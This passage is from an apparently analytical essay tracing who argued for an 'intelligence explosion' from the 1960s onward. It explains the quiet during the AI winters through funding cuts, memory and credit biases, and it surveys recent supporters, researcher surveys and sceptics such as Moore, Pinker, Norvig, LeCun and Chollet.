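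Funders had already begun to lose patience. In 1966 a committee advising the American government reported that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding for it ended. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill told Britain's Science Research Council that no part of AI had made the impact its researchers had promised, and British support shrank to a few universities. The American defence department also made cuts in the mid-1970s. Funding rose with the expert systems of the early 1980s and fell again at the end of the decade, when these systems proved expensive to maintain and the market for the special computers that ran them collapsed. People in the field call the two periods of reduced funding AI winters.

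There is direct evidence that researchers became careful about what they said. John Markoff wrote in The New York Times in 2005 that at the field's low point some computer scientists had avoided the term "artificial intelligence", "for fear of being viewed as wild-eyed dreamers". Researchers who avoided the field's name were unlikely to predict publicly that its machines would redesign themselves. McAllester complained on his blog that most computer science academics dismissed any talk of real success in AI. Stuart Russell, co-author of the field's standard textbook, reported that senior people who had never shown concern in public were privately taking the issue very seriously. Alexander quotes both remarks.

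If Shulman is right, most of the people who argued for an intelligence explosion during the AI winters should have had little to lose by doing so, and AI researchers should have returned to the subject as the field recovered.

| Year | Who | Position at the time | State of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1965 | Good | Statistician | Optimistic |
| 1970 | Minsky, in a disputed quotation | Professor at MIT | Optimistic, with funders losing patience |
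| 1985 | Solomonoff | His own one-man company | Boom in expert systems |
| 1988 | Hans Moravec | Roboticist at Carnegie Mellon | Start of the second winter |
| 1993 | Vinge | Mathematician and novelist | Second winter |
| 1996 | Yudkowsky | Seventeen years old, no post | Slow recovery |
| 1998 | Hanson | Social scientist | Slow recovery |
| 2012 | Hutter | Professor of computer science | Months before the neural-network boom |

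The table fits the prediction fairly well. Moravec is the main exception, because he worked in the field and, just as the second AI winter began, published a book about machines that would take over their own improvement. Good and Solomonoff also risked less than most researchers by speaking. Good, as a statistician, didn't depend on AI grants, and Solomonoff had no department whose reputation he could hurt. So professional risk may have affected who spoke even outside the AI winters.

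But researchers can also keep quiet about an idea because they think it is wrong. In 2009 a panel of leading researchers, convened by the main American AI society, reported overall scepticism about an intelligence explosion. Believers were not shut out, since McAllester chaired the panel's group on long-term control. And in the 1972 survey many computer scientists had already expected human-level AI to be a long way off. Disappointment probably made researchers less inclined to believe in an explosion as well as less willing to say they did, and public statements alone can't separate the two effects. Anonymous surveys could, but nobody seems to have asked researchers about the explosion argument during the winters.

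Whatever the reason, very little work was done. Yudkowsky quotes a 2010 review, written 45 years after Good published his argument, in which Anders Sandberg surveyed models of technological acceleration and found "a notable lack of models" of how an intelligence explosion could occur. Sandberg thought this might be the most important and hardest problem in the subject.

### The proponents nobody remembers

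The early proponents seem more eminent than the later ones partly because people remember the eminent supporters of an old idea and forget the rest, while they can see all the supporters of a current one.

Suppose that a hundred people supported the idea in 1965 and a hundred support it today, with five eminent people in each group. If, fifty years later, people still remember 80 per cent of the eminent supporters from 1965 but only 5 per cent of the others, they remember about nine supporters, four of them eminent. Almost half of the early supporters then seem to have been eminent, compared with 5 per cent of today's, even though the proportion was the same in both groups.

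Later writers have clearly remembered the famous proponents better than the obscure ones. Muehlhauser and Salamon's list of earlier discussions names only Turing, Good, von Neumann and Minsky from before 1985. It omits Campaigne, who discussed the last invention in 1964, and Cade, who wrote about machines and rival nations in 1966. People also search the writings of famous men more thoroughly. Muehlhauser's timeline, for example, includes von Neumann's Illinois lecture. An unknown engineer who came as close to the idea in 1949 would probably go unnoticed for a long time.

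There are probably a good many early writers on self-improving machines still to find, because so many of the known names turn up only once. Several, such as Thornton and Marshall, are known only because one or two historians went looking. Yudkowsky's introduction of Good mentions the Good–Turing estimator, which came out of wartime code-breaking. It uses the share of items seen only once to estimate the chance that the next one will be new. If a naturalist catches 20 butterflies and 12 of them are the only ones of their species in the net, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 12 in 20.

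Selection by hindsight can't fully explain the difference. It makes the early group look more distinguished than it was, but it doesn't remove eminent people from the later one. If a Turing Award winner had argued for an intelligence explosion in 1990, that person would be easy to find today. Such people really are scarce in the later group, and disappointment explains that better than hindsight does.

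### Credit for the famous and the early

Reputation also affects who gets the credit for an idea. In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton, drawing on interviews with Nobel Prize winners, described how a famous scientist gets most of the credit when he and an unknown one make the same discovery, separately or together. Merton called this the Matthew effect, after the verse in Matthew's Gospel in which those who have are given more.

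An idea can be credited to the most famous person associated with it. Von Neumann's link with the word "singularity" is a likely example. "Solomonoff's law" is a clearer one, because the argument is Yudkowsky's but is named after Solomonoff, the more distinguished man. This effect makes early proponents seem more important than they were. Anyone who then judges the idea by its proponents counts their fame twice, because it also helped bring them the credit.

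In *The first-mover advantage in scientific publication* (2009), the physicist Mark Newman found that early papers have an advantage that does not depend on fame. In his model, authors tend to cite papers that others have already cited. If a paper gains new citations in proportion to the number it has plus five, one with 20 citations gains them five times as fast as one with none. The first papers in a field start collecting citations before they have any competition and, according to the model, keep their lead indefinitely, almost regardless of their content. Newman found an effect of about the predicted size in several of the fields he tested, along with a few late papers that received far more citations than the model predicted.

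His model fits this case only loosely, since neither Good's earlier texts nor Solomonoff's essay gained much from coming early, probably because there was no field until about 2000. When one formed, its members chose a founding text from the ones they knew.

### The pattern since 2010

Alexander recalls that in about 2007, when he raised worries about AI, most people told him to come back when somebody other than "random Internet crackpots" shared them. After Stephen Hawking, Bill Gates and Elon Musk expressed concern, people objected instead that no real AI expert was worried. In reply, his 2015 post listed ten living researchers, nearly all of them professors or former professors. He included people who expected a singularity fairly soon as well as people who warned of extreme danger, which are different opinions. Russell is on the list for his warnings. McAllester, Jürgen Schmidhuber,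 Murray Shanahan and Richard Sutton had come closer to Good's argument, by predicting an explosion or by saying that the step from human-level AI to something far beyond it could be very fast. Legg had forecast a boom in AI from about 2020 and human-level AI in the mid-2020s, though he added that many people would not accept that it had happened.

More famous names have followed. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2018 Turing Award and the 2024 Nobel Prize in physics for his work on neural networks, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. In 2024 he, Yoshua Bengio and many colleagues published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* in *Science*. They saw no fundamental reason for progress to stop at the human level, and noted that AI already helps people write programs and design chips, so progress in AI speeds up further progress. Their co-authors included Andrew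 Yao, who won the Turing Award largely for his work in complexity theory. In October 2025 Hinton and Bengio also signed a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public supports it.

The heads of the laboratories have made stronger claims about speed. In June 2025 Altman wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "the takeoff has started", and he described the help researchers were already getting from AI as an early form of recursive self-improvement. Altman knows things about his company's systems that outsiders don't, but he also raises money on such expectations. Hinton had given up his salary at Google before he spoke, so he is a more disinterested witness, though his warnings are more about losing control of machines than about how quickly they will improve.

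Judged by prizes, today's proponents outrank Good and Solomonoff, neither of whom won the Turing Award. The critic's observation was fair for its time but is now out of date. This also counts against the complexity explanation, because eminent researchers have come back to the idea even though complexity theory is as true as it was in 1990. Shulman's explanation predicts their return, since AI has improved enormously since then.

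Opinion among ordinary researchers has moved much less. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked some of them about a version of Good's argument in which AI does nearly all research and development, and the feedback makes technological progress more than ten times as fast within five years. In 2016, 29 per cent thought the argument likely or quite likely to be broadly correct, 21 per cent gave it about an even chance and 50 per cent thought it unlikely or quite unlikely. In 2023, the year after ChatGPT appeared, just over half gave it at least an even chance. The idea therefore had more support in 2016 than public dismissals suggested, but it was still far from a consensus in 2023. Most of those invited did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the future of AI.

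In an earlier survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, experts' answers depended heavily on the timescale. The typical expert gave a 75 per cent chance that machines would greatly surpass people within thirty years of reaching human level, but only a 10 per cent chance that they would do so within two years. A researcher can therefore agree that machines will greatly surpass people and still reject the word "explosion" because the change would be too slow.

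The idea has had eminent sceptics throughout. *Criticisms of intelligence explosion* quotes Gordon Moore, of Moore's law, who thought that intellectual ability was not enough. People can also manipulate things with their fingers, and he didn't see how machines would match this. His objection is weak against an explosion in software, but it is a good one about factories and laboratories. The psychologist Steven Pinker compared the singularity to futuristic fantasies from his childhood that had never arrived. That is a reason to ask for evidence, though it applies equally to fantasies that did come true.

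Peter Norvig, then Google's director of research and Russell's co-author, questioned whether progress was accelerating at all. According to Reason (2007), he looked at how past forecasts had gone wrong. One of his examples was a 1986 novel by Clarke, set 1,500 years in the future, in which humanity has to choose which books to scan before the Earth is destroyed. It is an odd example for a sceptic, because Clarke expected far too little progress. Google was already scanning books by the million in 2007.

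Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has long maintained that human-level AI will arrive gradually and that language models alone will not produce it. AI systems have since done much that sceptics about language models did not expect, but human-level AI may still arrive gradually, and progress could accelerate afterwards. François Chollet, who created a widely used programming library for neural networks, attacked Good's argument more directly in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017). He argued that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, so a better brain alone gains little. He added that science already improves its own tools, yet has advanced at a roughly steady pace while the number of scientists has grown exponentially. This observation about science is much like Thorstad's, and the same reply applies. The point about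 culture is harder to dismiss, because Newton would have achieved much less in a society without mathematics. But an AI trained on most of what people have written starts with that culture, and copies of the AI working alongside it can add to that culture.
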